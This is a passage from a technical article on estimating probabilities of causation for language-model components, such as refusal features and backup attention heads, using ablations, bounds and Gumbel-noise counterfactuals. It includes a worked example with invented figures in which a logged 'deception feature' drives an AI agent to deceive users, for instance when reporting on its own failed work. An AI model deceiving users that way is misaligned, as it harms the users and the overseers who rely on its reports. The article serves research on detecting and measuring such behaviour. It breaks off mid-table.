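Since every refusal by the intact model occurred with the component present, dividing the bounds on PNS by 0.60 gives a range for PN of 0.33 to 1. The paper's figures would fit a component on which a third of the refusals depend, or one on which all of them depend. In the second case, ablation would have to remove all 60 refusals in every 100 prompts and make the model refuse the 40 prompts it used to answer. PS is undefined because no prompt lacks the component.

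Monotonicity would rule out new refusals and set PNS at 0.20 and PN at 0.33.

The range is often narrower in practice. In the neuron-ablation study described at the start, a Llama model's refusals fell from 90 of 100 prompts to 34. The intact model answered only 10 prompts, so at most 10 of the 34 refusals can be new. At least 24 were therefore among the original 90, so ablation removed between 56 and 66 of those. This puts PN between 0.62 and 0.73 without assuming monotonicity.

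Authors can also narrow the range by reporting how often the component was active. Suppose that, in the first example, the feature was active in only half of the refusals, or 30 refusals per 100 prompts. Switching it off can't change the outcome on prompts where it was already off, so the net fall of 20 refusals must come from prompts where it was active. If we define PN over only the 30 refusals with an active feature, it is at least 20/30, or 0.67.

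### Narrowing the range by category

Rates for separate categories of prompt can narrow the range much further. Suppose the same paper divides its prompts into two equal categories:

| | Refusals, intact | Refusals, ablated | Lowest PNS | Highest PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Category B | 20% | 80% | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Average of the two categories | 60% | 40% | **0.50** | **0.60** |
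| All prompts pooled | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Every refusal in category A depends on the component. In category B, the model originally refused 20% of prompts, and anywhere from none to all of those refusals may depend on it. Averaging the lower and upper limits across the two categories gives a PNS between 0.50 and 0.60. Dividing by the original overall refusal rate of 0.60 gives a PN between 0.83 and 1.

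The categories also show that monotonicity fails. Refusals in category B rise by 60 points, so the component must have been preventing refusals on at least 60% of those prompts. Assuming monotonicity and using only the pooled rates would have given a PNS of 0.20, less than half of its lowest possible value.

Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, developed this method for medical data. They calculate the Tian–Pearl limits within each category and average them, weighting each category by its size. For PN, they weight each category by its share of the cases with both cause and effect. The averaged range is never wider than the pooled one, because the pooled formula uses the same term for the whole population (here, the difference between the rates), whereas the averaged version uses the tightest term in each category. The averaged range is no narrower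 if the same term is tightest in every category, as it would be if both had rates of 60% and 40%.

The categories can be confounders, but Kuroki and Cai show that the method also works with variables that affect only the outcome, as the topic of a request often does. Properties fixed before either run, such as topic or language, are the safest choice. Reply length would be a poor choice, because ablation can change it and move a prompt into another category.

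Smaller categories generally give narrower ranges. If each prompt is its own category, every rate is 0% or 100%, so the upper and lower limits are equal and the result is the same as counting paired runs. Researchers who have run the same prompts both ways can therefore publish each prompt's outcome in both runs, so that readers can count the pairs instead of calculating a range.

### Combining logs with an experiment

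Now suppose a company runs an AI agent and logs whether a "deception feature" was active in each conversation and whether reviewers later judged the conversation deceptive. It can't replay the conversations, because it has deleted the users' messages and the websites that the agent visited have changed. The log gives these invented figures per 1,000 conversations:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
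| Feature active | 30 | 70 |
| Feature inactive | 10 | 890 |

So P(x, y) = 0.03, P(x, y′) = 0.07, P(x′, y) = 0.01 and P(x′, y′) = 0.89. The deception rate is 30% when the feature is active and 1.1% when it is inactive. The relative risk is therefore 27, and the naive attributable fraction is 1 − 1/27 = 0.96. This suggests that when the feature was active, nearly all the deception depended on it.

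The company then suppresses the feature on a new sample of similar tasks and finds deception in 2% of them. The lower limit on PN from the combined data is:

PN ≥ [P(y) − P(y_x′)] / P(x, y) = (0.04 − 0.02) / 0.03 = 0.67

PN is between 20/30, or about 0.67, and 1, so the lower limit is well below 0.96. In 1,000 conversations like those in the log, the feature is active in 100, of which 30 are deceptive and 70 are honest. Another 10 are deceptive without the feature, and they stay deceptive under suppression because there is nothing to suppress. A 2% rate under suppression means 20 deceptive conversations in total, so the other 10 must be among the 100 where the feature was active. If all 10 were deceptive before suppression, the other 20 of the original 30 depended on the feature, and PN is 20/30. If suppression made some of the 70 honest conversations deceptive, more than 20 of the original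 30 depended on the feature. If all 10 came from the honest group, all 30 depended on it, and PN is 1.

The attributable fraction assumes instead that, without the feature, these 100 conversations would have been deceptive as rarely as the rest, at 1.1%. In fact the rate would have been 10%, nine times as high. The feature could be most active on tasks that give the agent a reason to deceive, such as reporting on its own failed work, and some of those tasks would lead to deception anyway. Tian and Pearl's correction for confounding gives the same answer:

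0.963 + (0.011 − 0.020) / 0.03 = 0.963 − 0.296 = 0.667

The correction lowers the estimate here because the feature is active where deception is already more likely. In the lawsuit over drug *x*, it raised the estimate because the people most likely to die avoided the drug.

The suppression experiment does not constrain PS and leaves PNS between 0.02 and 0.92. To narrow the range for each, the company would also have to force the feature on in a sample of tasks and measure the deception rate.

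The calculation also requires the log and the experiment to come from the same population of tasks and the same version of the model. Suppressing the feature can't change conversations where it was inactive, so at least 1% of all conversations must remain deceptive and at least 89% must remain honest. The deception rate under suppression must therefore be between 1% and 11%, and a result outside that range would mean that the two sources don't match. If the company is certain that the feature never prevents deception, the rate also can't exceed the ordinary 4%. A rate of 6% would then indicate a mismatch, but without that certainty it could mean that the feature sometimes prevents deception. The observed 2% passes both checks, but data from two somewhat different sets of tasks might pass them too.

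A company that can't run experiments could compare conversations within categories, such as the type of task. Kuroki and Cai give formulas for PN and PNS from observational data alone. The formulas require monotonicity and categories that account for all confounding. Using additional variables to define the categories can make the estimate less precise. In one of their simulations with 500 cases, the variance of the PN estimate rose from 0.0071 to 0.0113 when they added a variable that was related to the exposure but had no separate effect on the outcome.

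### Sampling error

The calculations so far treat the observed rates as exact. For paired runs, ordinary confidence intervals for a proportion are enough to show the sampling error. In the red-team example they are about 0.95 ± 0.02 for PN, 0.30 ± 0.06 for PS and 0.73 ± 0.03 for PNS. PS is the least certain because it comes from only 200 prompts. These margins assume that the prompts are independent. If the 1,000 prompts were 50 templates reworded 20 times each, the effective sample could be much closer to 50.

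When the data give only a range, each end of the range has its own sampling error. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, work out how many cases are needed to estimate the ends to a chosen precision. Each end is the largest or smallest of several terms, and each term is a simple formula in the observed rates. Their approach, the delta method, treats a small error in a rate as producing a proportional error in the formula. For the PNS term that combines the most rates, the worst-case 95% margin of error is:

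1.96 × √(1/m + 1/(4n))

Here *m* is the number of experimental cases, split equally between the two conditions, and *n* is the number of observational cases. When *m* = *n*, a margin of 0.05 requires 1,921 cases of each kind. An earlier method, from 2022, required 6,147.

The sample-size formula that Cheng and colleagues print for unequal numbers of experimental cases (*m*) and observational cases (*n*) has the ratio *m*/*n* upside down. The margin above implies that *m* must be at least 1,537 × (1 + m/(4n)). With ten times as many observational as experimental cases, this is about 1,575 experimental cases. The printed formula gives about 5,380 because it wrongly raises the requirement as *n* grows relative to *m*.

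In their simulations, the average error fell below 0.05 with fewer than 300 cases, and they suggest that 500 may be enough in practice. But an average error of 0.05 is a weaker standard than a margin that holds in 95% of samples, so we would not rely on the smaller number for a safety claim.

PN and PS can need far larger samples, because their formulas divide by P(x, y) or P(x′, y′), which may be small. In the deception example, P(x, y) is 0.03, so an error of half a percentage point in the suppressed rate shifts the lower limit on PN by 0.17. Using the delta method, we calculate that 1,921 logged conversations and 1,921 suppressed runs would give a lower limit of 0.67 ± 0.27. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 55,500 of each.

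Replaying conversations would take much less work. If the true PN is two-thirds, a company can estimate it to within 0.05 by replaying only about 340 deceptive conversations in which the feature was active. If 30 in every 1,000 logged conversations are of this kind, a log of about 11,400 would contain enough of them. Replaying would also estimate PN itself, not just a lower limit. A company that expects to investigate rare behaviour therefore has a good reason to store everything needed to replay its agents' conversations, including the web pages and tool results they received, as far as its privacy rules allow.

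The usual confidence intervals fail when two terms tie for the tightest limit. In the example with refusal rates of 60% and 40%, the upper limit on PNS is the smaller of P(y_x) and P(y′_x′), which are both 0.60. With 500 separate prompts in each condition, the two estimates would each vary by about 0.02, and the estimated limit, which is the smaller of them, would average about 0.588 instead of 0.60. A component with no effect produces a tie at the lower limit, between zero and the average effect. The standard bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also fails at ties. Cheng and colleagues instead simulate many small random changes to the estimated rates and measure how far the limit moves each time. They regard exact ties as rare, but ties at the lower limit may be common in interpretability research because components that do nothing are common there.

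Dividing prompts into many small categories causes a similar bias. Suppose a component has no effect, the model refuses half of all prompts, and a researcher tests 20 prompts in each category with the component and a different 20 without it. By chance, the refusal rate will be higher with the component in some categories and lower in others. The formula replaces negative differences with zero but keeps positive ones, so the average lower limit on PNS is about 0.06 when it should be 0.

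## Handling randomly sampled outputs

Counting paired runs works for a deterministic model because each prompt has exactly one outcome with the component and one without it. But language models usually sample each token from the probabilities they compute, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal in one run and an answer in the next.

Suppose a refusal feature is active on a prompt. The intact model refuses the prompt in 70% of runs, and the ablated model refuses it in 30%. A researcher can estimate both rates as precisely as they like by repeating the runs. PN, however, concerns a refusal that has already happened. Whether the ablated model would have answered in that run depends on what its random draws would have been.

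The coupling of the two runs is the rule that links their random draws. The four response types now describe pairs of runs, and the limits derived earlier still apply, so PNS is between 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 and 0.70. Since the feature is active in every run of this prompt, PN is PNS divided by 0.7, which is between 0.57 and 1. If the draws are independent, PNS is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and PN is 0.70.

The range of possible PNS values is narrow when one of the rates is close to 0 or 1. With refusal rates of 99% and 5%, PNS is between 0.94 and 0.95 whatever the coupling.

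### Why fixing the seed is not enough

Computers generate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed. Reusing the seed reproduces the same numbers, but this may not be enough to handle the randomness in a model's outputs. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) describes a common way to turn a random number into a token. The sampler goes through the vocabulary in a fixed order, adding up the tokens' probabilities, and stops at the token that takes the total past the random number.

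Suppose the first word of the reply decides whether it is a refusal. The intact model opens with "Sorry" 70% of the time and "Here" 30%, while the ablated model opens with "Sorry" 30% of the time and "Sure" 70%. If both models sample using the same random number and the vocabulary lists "Sorry" first, the intact model refuses when the number is below 0.7 and the ablated model refuses when it is below 0.3. The outcomes differ only when the number is between 0.3 and 0.7, so PNS is 0.40.

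If "Sure" is moved to the front of the list, the intact model still refuses below 0.7, but the ablated model says "Sure" below 0.7 and "Sorry" above it. Ablation now removes every original refusal, so PNS is 0.70 and PN is 1. Reordering the vocabulary has moved PN from one end of its range to the other without changing how often either model refuses.

### Gumbel-max sampling

Gumbel-max sampling produces the same probabilities without depending on the order of the vocabulary:

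1. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token.
2. The sampler draws a separate noise value for each token from the Gumbel distribution. One way is to draw a number R evenly between 0 and 1 and compute −log(−log R).
3. The sampler adds each token's noise to its logit and outputs the token with the highest total.
4. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process with new noise.

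All the randomness is in the noise, so a researcher can save it, ablate a component and replay the same noise on the new logits. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) reuses noise this way to generate altered versions of student writing, and has a setting for how strongly the old noise influences the new text. Storing the noise need not take much space, since the method in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) needs extra memory only in proportion to the length of the text.

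When the noise is replayed, the output can switch to another token only if the intervention raises that token's probability relative to the original token's, a property called counterfactual stability. If the only possible openings were "Sorry" and "Sure", the intact model would refuse whenever the ablated model did, and PNS would equal its lower limit of 0.40.

With the three openings above, the PNS is slightly higher. Both runs refuse only if "Sorry" beats "Here" in the intact run and "Sure" in the ablated run. This has probability 1/(1 + 0.3/0.7 + 0.7/0.3) = 0.27, so the PNS is 0.43. The table compares the couplings for this example.

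| Coupling | Refuses only when intact (PNS) | Refuses both times | Refuses only when ablated | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same random number, "Sorry" listed first | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Same Gumbel noise | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Independent draws | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Same random number, "Sure" listed first | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 |

### Recovering the noise behind an existing text

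Logs of past conversations rarely include the noise. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to reconstruct noise that could have produced a given text. At each position, the method runs the original model to get the logits, then draws a plausible total (logit plus noise) for the token that appeared. It then draws totals for all the other tokens, none of which may exceed the first. Subtracting the logits from the totals gives the noise.

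The method takes a set of noise that could have produced the original text and adds it to the altered model's logits to generate a new text token by token. If the new text runs longer than the original, the extra tokens use fresh noise. Many sets of noise could have produced the original text, so repeating the procedure can give different counterfactual texts.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects in two models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. Their interventions were:

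- editing GPT2-XL's weights so that it places the Louvre in Rome, or koalas in New Zealand
- steering a model towards truthful answers
- steering biographies of men towards those of women
- training LLaMA3 to follow instructions

One experiment took the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences and let the original model continue them for up to 25 tokens. It then generated each altered model's counterfactual continuations by replaying the same sampling noise. Few of the sentences had anything to do with the interventions, so a precise intervention should have left them almost unchanged. The two factual edits came closest, but still changed the text by 10–15%, measured by edit distance. After instruction training, for example, a continuation about an Egyptian weightlifter became one about a squash player. Random variation between runs can't explain these differences, because replaying the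 noise without an intervention reproduces the original text exactly. However, some of the edit distance arises because one changed word affects all the words after it.

They also tested the Louvre edit on 75 texts in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris. In the counterfactual versions, 54.6% placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. The 54.6% has the form of a PN because it is the share of existing outputs that would have been different under the intervention. It depends on the choice of Gumbel noise.

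Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Other noise models fit the same token probabilities but give different counterfactuals, and some also have counterfactual stability. They justify Gumbel noise with a classic theory of choice, in which each option gets a score plus independent noise from a common distribution, and the option with the highest total is chosen. Under this theory, when there are more than two options, only Gumbel noise gives the probabilities that language models use. But no experiment on a model's outputs can show that the theory describes what would have happened in a past run.

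### Treating the draws as pure chance

Beckers rejects the search for the right noise because, if sampling is truly random, the original run gives no information about how the draws would have gone under other conditions. To find out what the model might have output for a different prompt, we can run it on that prompt. This requires no access to the sampler, so it also works for commercial models.

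Beckers also argues that the bias towards the original output is useful for some purposes but unhelpful for explanation, where researchers look for small changes that produce very different outputs. The paper covers changes to the prompt and leaves changes to the model's parameters for later work, but the same reasoning would apply to an ablation. Under that reasoning, the PN for our prompt is the chance that a new ablated run ends in an answer, which is 0.70.

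Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, get the same kind of result by explicitly assuming that the outcomes under different values of a cause are independent once all the outcome's other direct causes are known. PN, PS and PNS then each have a single value rather than a range. They consider the assumption reasonable when researchers can observe all those direct causes. On a single prompt, a researcher knows the weights, the prompt and the intervention, so only the sampling is unknown.

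For a set of prompts, the researcher has to multiply the rates within each prompt before combining them. If prompt *i* has refusal rates *pᵢ* intact and *qᵢ* ablated, then:

PN = Σ pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / Σ pᵢ

Suppose the set contains our prompt and another that the model always refuses, with or without the feature. The correct PN is 0.49/1.7 = 0.29. Averaging the refusal rates across the two prompts first gives 0.85 with the feature and 0.65 without it, and a PN of 0.35, which is too high.

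With independent draws, even a component that does nothing gets a positive score, as it does with Chen and colleagues' product of two rates. If ablation left our prompt's refusal rate at 70%, a second run would still turn 30% of the refusals into answers. A researcher should therefore also rerun the intact model to measure how many refusals disappear by chance. For our prompt, PN exceeds this baseline by 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, which equals the average effect. For a single prompt with independent draws, PN therefore provides no information beyond the two refusal rates.

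### Narrowing the range

*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) extends this approach to cases with hidden causes. Suppose a paper reports refusal rates of 70% and 30% for a large set of prompts but gives no rates for individual prompts. Each prompt is then a hidden state. Within each hidden state, the effect has probability *b* with the cause and *c* without it, and the two outcomes are independent. PNS is the average of *b*(1 − *c*) over the hidden states.

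Allowing for chance does not change the Tian–Pearl bounds. Watson and Beckers prove this by showing that a deterministic model can reproduce every joint probability of any model with chance. It needs only eight hidden types, each with the right share of the population, which match the eight cells of Tian and Pearl's linear programme. Conversely, a deterministic model is a model with chance in which every probability is 0 or 1.

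This approach allows assumptions that a deterministic model can't express. Under the margin condition, the relevant probabilities stay at least ε away from 0 and 1 in every hidden state. Under stochastic monotonicity, the cause never lowers the probability of the effect in any hidden state. This is weaker than ordinary monotonicity, because in an individual pair of runs the effect can still, by chance, occur without the cause but not with it. The table applies the approach's formulas to the two published rates, with the feature active on every prompt.

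| Assumption | PNS | PN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40–0.70 | 0.57–1 |
| Refusal rates between 10% and 90% on every prompt, intact and ablated | 0.45–0.61 | 0.64–0.87 |
| Ablation never raises a prompt's refusal rate | 0.40–0.55 | 0.57–0.79 |
| Ablation never creates a refusal in any pair of runs | 0.40 | 0.57 |

PNS reaches its upper limit of 0.55 if the model always refuses 40% of the prompts with the feature and never without it, and refuses the other 60% half the time either way. Ablation has no effect on that second group, but a quarter of its pairs still change from a refusal to an answer by chance, which adds 0.15 to PNS.

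Watson and Beckers' third assumption, soft exogeneity, limits confounding by requiring that the probability of having the cause differ by at most δ between any hidden state and the population as a whole. It can't narrow the range from an ablation experiment, because the researcher already controls the cause. With logs, it would help only if a property broader than the exact prompt, such as the topic, accounted for all the confounding. A prompt determines whether a feature is active on its last token, so if the hidden state is the prompt itself, the probability of having the cause is always 0 or 1, and δ must be so large that the assumption has no effect.

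Watson and Beckers tested both the margin condition and soft exogeneity on models fitted to real data, so that they knew the true answers. One model described the effect of education on income, with age as the hidden cause. At the true margin of about 0.122, the width of the range fell from 0.344 to 0.069 for PN and from 0.161 to 0.030 for PNS. The other described how a job-search programme for unemployed people affected depression. At the true δ of about 0.0125, all three ranges narrowed by about 40%.

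In practice, nobody knows the true margin or δ, and a wrong value can give a range that excludes the truth. The income data, for example, were compatible with margins up to about 0.159, well above the true value. Watson and Beckers suggest reporting the range for several values. They also call 0.122 optimistic, because a more detailed hidden state than age would push some probabilities closer to 0 or 1. The same problem is likely with language models. They may refuse blunt harmful requests almost every time, and a margin of 0.1 would then be false for a set of such requests. Anyone who can run the model should measure each prompt's rates instead of assuming a margin.

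Stochastic monotonicity can still settle a practical question. Watson and Beckers consider a treatment that raises recovery from 21% to 49%, and a cautious rule that allows it only if the probability of harm is below 14%. Harm here means that a patient does not recover with the treatment but would have without it. Trial data combined with invented observational data show only that this probability is at most 16%, which is not enough to tell whether the treatment meets the rule. Assuming stochastic monotonicity lowers the upper bound to 11.5%, so the rule allows the treatment.

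### Choosing between the methods

Deterministic output, where the model always picks the most likely token, is the right choice if people will use the model that way. Otherwise it can badly misrepresent the sampled behaviour. If the first word determines whether the model refuses, our prompt gets a PN of 1 because ablation changes the most likely opening from "Sorry" to "Sure". A prompt whose refusal rate falls from 90% to 60% gets a PN of 0, although ablation removes a third of its refusals.

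Shared Gumbel noise is best for comparing texts side by side and finding unintended changes. It can also reduce the number of pairs needed to measure the average effect, because the coupling changes how much the difference varies between pairs without changing the average effect itself. For our prompt, the variance per pair is 0.42 with independent draws and 0.24 with the coupling that gives a PNS of 0.40, so a researcher using that coupling would need about 43% fewer pairs for the same precision. Researchers should always name the noise model when they report a PN based on shared noise.

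Independent draws are the most practical way to estimate a single PN figure, because they require only ordinary reruns. That figure should appear next to the baseline from rerunning the intact model.

If a safety claim has to hold under any coupling, the researcher should report the bounds. On our prompt, the lower bound of 0.57 is enough to show that more than half of the refusals depend on the feature. For a set of prompts, the researcher can treat each prompt as its own category and average the bounds, as Kuroki and Cai do. Each prompt then needs many runs to avoid the small-sample bias described earlier.

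### Long agent runs

Shared noise becomes less useful as the output gets longer. After the first changed token, the two runs have different texts, so the noise that selected a particular word in one run is applied to an unrelated choice in the other. If each token has a 0.1% chance of changing, about 37% of 1,000-token runs stay identical, but almost no 10,000-token runs do. An agent's environment adds more randomness, such as changing search results. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) therefore includes the environment in its causal model as well as the agent's token noise.

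A counterfactual output can also repeat the original token with a different meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Replaying the noise from the first scene makes option 2 more likely in the second, even though the original choice was cautious.

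Their alternative links the two runs by the meaning of the action, such as "cautious", then picks an action that fits. They tested it on 250 short biographies written by GPT2-XL, which they steered from male to female. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases when they replayed token noise and in 4% with their method. They designed the method to preserve the profession, so this result does not show that 4% is closer to the truth. If a researcher set the method to preserve refusal, PN would tend to fall below the 0.70 that independent draws give.

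For a long run, testing the decision directly is more informative. A developer can save the agent's full state just before it deceives a user or refuses a task, then sample many short continuations from that point with and without the component. The rates of the behaviour in the two sets then describe that decision, and the runs have little time to diverge.

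## Handling backup and interacting components

A component can have a low PN and still contribute a lot to a behaviour, because another component may take over when a researcher removes it. PS can often reveal this, as can tests that alter several components at once. To keep the arithmetic simple, we again consider models that always give the same output to the same input.

### Two circuits with the same PNS

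Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B, each active on half of all prompts, independently of the other. Then a quarter of prompts activate both components, a quarter activate only A, a quarter only B, and a quarter neither.

In the first circuit, either component is enough to produce the behaviour. When A is active, removing it stops the behaviour only if B is inactive, so A's PN is 0.5. The behaviour is absent only when neither component is active, and switching A on then always produces it, so A's PS is 1.

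In the second circuit, the behaviour occurs only when both components are active. Removing A always stops it, so A's PN is 1. Among the prompts where A is inactive, switching A on produces the behaviour only if B is active. B is active in half of these prompts, so A's PS is 0.5.

A's PNS and average effect are both 0.5 in each circuit. A determines whether the behaviour occurs on the half of prompts where B is inactive in the first circuit, and on the half where B is active in the second. The circuits can therefore be distinguished only by looking at the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency separately.

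Now suppose that, in the first circuit, an earlier part of the model makes B active exactly when A is. Removing A then never stops the behaviour, so A's PN falls to 0.

| Circuit | Rate with A forced on | Rate with A forced off | PN of A | PS of A | PNS of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices, independent | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both required, independent | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
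| Either suffices, always active together | 100% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last circuit, A's PS of 1 shows that it is not idle, since switching on an idle component would never produce the behaviour. A researcher who ablated A only on prompts that already show the behaviour would see no change and might wrongly conclude that it is. If A activated B, ablating A would also switch off B, and A's PN would be 1.

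*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result for activation patching. Noising tests necessity by copying a component's value from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt. It can't find every member of a group in which any one member suffices. Denoising tests sufficiency by copying the original value into a run on the altered prompt, and it can't find every member of a group that must act together. The smallest circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour can also leave out alternatives, because it needs only one connection from each group in which any one suffices.

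### Compensation after an ablation

Real models compensate for missing parts, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect in 2023. They gave a Chinchilla model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was how much the layer's own output added to the logit of the most likely next token. The second was how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer.

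For most prompts and layers, the ablation did less damage than the loss of the layer's own contribution would cause. They had expected it to do at least as much, since it could also disrupt later layers. A later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, the other main type of layer, normally lower the leading token's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the layer's own contribution accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation.

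Partial compensation can reduce PN to 0. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal margin is above zero. On one prompt the margin is 2, and a component contributes 3 to it. Without compensation, removing the component would lower the margin to −1 and the model would answer. If later layers restore 70% of the loss, the margin falls only to 1.1 and the model still refuses.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the backup effect in individual attention heads of GPT-2 small. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink. Three heads are mainly responsible for writing "Mary". Removing all three lowered the average margin between "Mary" and "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the backups together did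 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The model still prefers "Mary" at a margin of 2.29, so on a typical prompt even the three main heads together would fail a test of necessity.

Researchers disagree about what happens inside a model when one component seems to take over for another that was removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that nothing new switches on. Suppose one component raises a token's logit by 5, and a later one always subtracts 60% of whatever it receives from the first. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 2. The later component looks like a backup even though it followed the same rule throughout.

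To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how later components responded. A component that compensates only after a large disruption should stay flat and then jump, whereas one that always follows the same rule should respond in a straight line. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 had a fitted line with a reliable slope. For 52 of these, the contribution rose as the main neurons' signal weakened. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2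 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed a straight line, and all seven worked against the signal from the main heads. These results may not describe compensation in general, because they cover only two tasks and, in the true-or-false task, the researchers chose components whose output vocabulary concerned truth or falsity.

The results of Gong and colleagues partly fit this account. They describe the backups as dormant, but the backups already contributed 0.57 before any ablation, and their response grew gradually as more main heads were removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As ten heads were removed one at a time, the backup heads contributed more, and heads that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped doing so.

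We compute PN the same way for both mechanisms, because later layers should be free to respond in either case, but the mechanism affects how we interpret a low value. If a backup takes over after the ablation, the small effect does not show what the component did in the original run. If later layers were already subtracting part of the component's contribution and the ablation stops this, the small effect accurately measures the component's net contribution.

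### Causes that single ablations miss

Philosophers discuss the same problem using two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have broken the bottle, the breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which would otherwise have broken the bottle. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so by a simple test of necessity, her throw did not cause the break.

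Mueller applies this distinction to neural networks. Two components overdetermine the output when both are active and either alone would be enough to produce it. A component that has a backup preempts that backup. Mueller expects an ordinary ablation to find the preempting component but to miss the backup until the preempting component is removed. This is true only if the backup is imperfect, as in the Hydra experiments. If the backup were perfect, ablation would miss both components, because removing either one alone would not change the output.

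In 2024, Mueller knew of preemption in large language models but of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination. Several causes of one output usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. An exception could arise if A and B each push a later neuron close to its maximum, because removing either one would then make little difference, even on a continuous scale. A yes-or-no outcome makes such cases more likely, since two components that add to the margin can each be enough to keep it above zero.

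Mueller recommends both ablating active components and injecting high values into inactive ones. These are the tests behind PN and PS. Together they would find A in all three circuits in the table, but they may still miss a backup that later layers use only in unusual circumstances.

### Ablating sets

The most direct remedy is to remove several components at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives a precedent from neuroscience. Mice had to remember a planned movement during a delay, and activity in a region found in both halves of the brain predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced the region in one half, the activity soon recovered. When they silenced it in both halves, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay.

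The PN of a set of components is the share of cases in which removing the whole set would have stopped the behaviour. In the last circuit in the table, PN is 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for the pair.

The number of sets to test grows quickly with set size. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and each must be tested on many prompts. Removing a large set can also impair the model in general. Even when a set has a high PN, that does not show how much each member contributed.

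Gong and colleagues narrow the search by starting from the main components that a researcher has already found. They measure how much damage removing each remaining head does to the intact model, then repeat this with the main heads missing. A head counts as a backup if removing it does more damage the second time. This requires only two ablation experiments per candidate, plus two baselines that all candidates share. On the Mary and John task, a documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model alone. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model, so detecting one requires some test with the main components missing.

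The method works only if the researcher removes the right components first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the backups ranked no better than chance. The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Across 12 further tests, the ranking agreed with a direct measure of compensation in 11, but the average agreement was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect.

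Greedy search builds a set by repeatedly adding the component whose removal does the most further damage. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with testing attention heads individually, in five models that had to copy a domain name or IP address from the prompt. Individual tests selected 20 heads and greedy search selected up to 10. Only three to five heads were on both lists, although removing either set was equally damaging. Which heads were identified as responsible therefore depended heavily on the search method. The greedy search also considered only the 30 heads that did the most damage when removed individually, so it would probably have missed a backup head whose removal alone had no effect.

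### Freezing backups and actual causation

Another remedy is to remove a component while freezing its backups at the values they had in the original run. When Gong and colleagues did this with the eight documented backups, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

Freezing requires the researcher to know which components to freeze. Freezing everything except the component under study would avoid that choice but leave only that component's direct effect on the output. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have almost no direct effect, yet ablating them does a lot of damage because they act through later layers. Freezing can also create combinations of activations that never occur naturally, which carries the risks described earlier for patching.

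Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation, which defines the causes of a particular event, gives this procedure a formal basis. It lets the investigator hold parts of the situation fixed while changing the suspected cause. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses Halpern's 2015 version, in which the investigator may hold other variables only at their actual values. A set of variables is a cause if changing it while holding others fixed in this way would prevent the outcome, and if no smaller part of the set would be enough.

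When a component has a backup, the researcher holds the backup inactive, as it was in the original run, and removes the component. The behaviour stops, so the component counts as a cause, which matches intuition.

Overdetermination is harder because, if A and B were both active, holding B at its actual value keeps B active, so removing A still changes nothing. Under the 2015 version, only the pair is a cause. Earlier versions also let the investigator give B a value it did not have, which makes each component a cause by itself. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) likewise counts every arsonist as a cause of a fire that any one of them could have started alone.

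Four ablations on the same prompt can separate these cases:

| What happens in the original run | Remove A | Remove A, hold B at its original value | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
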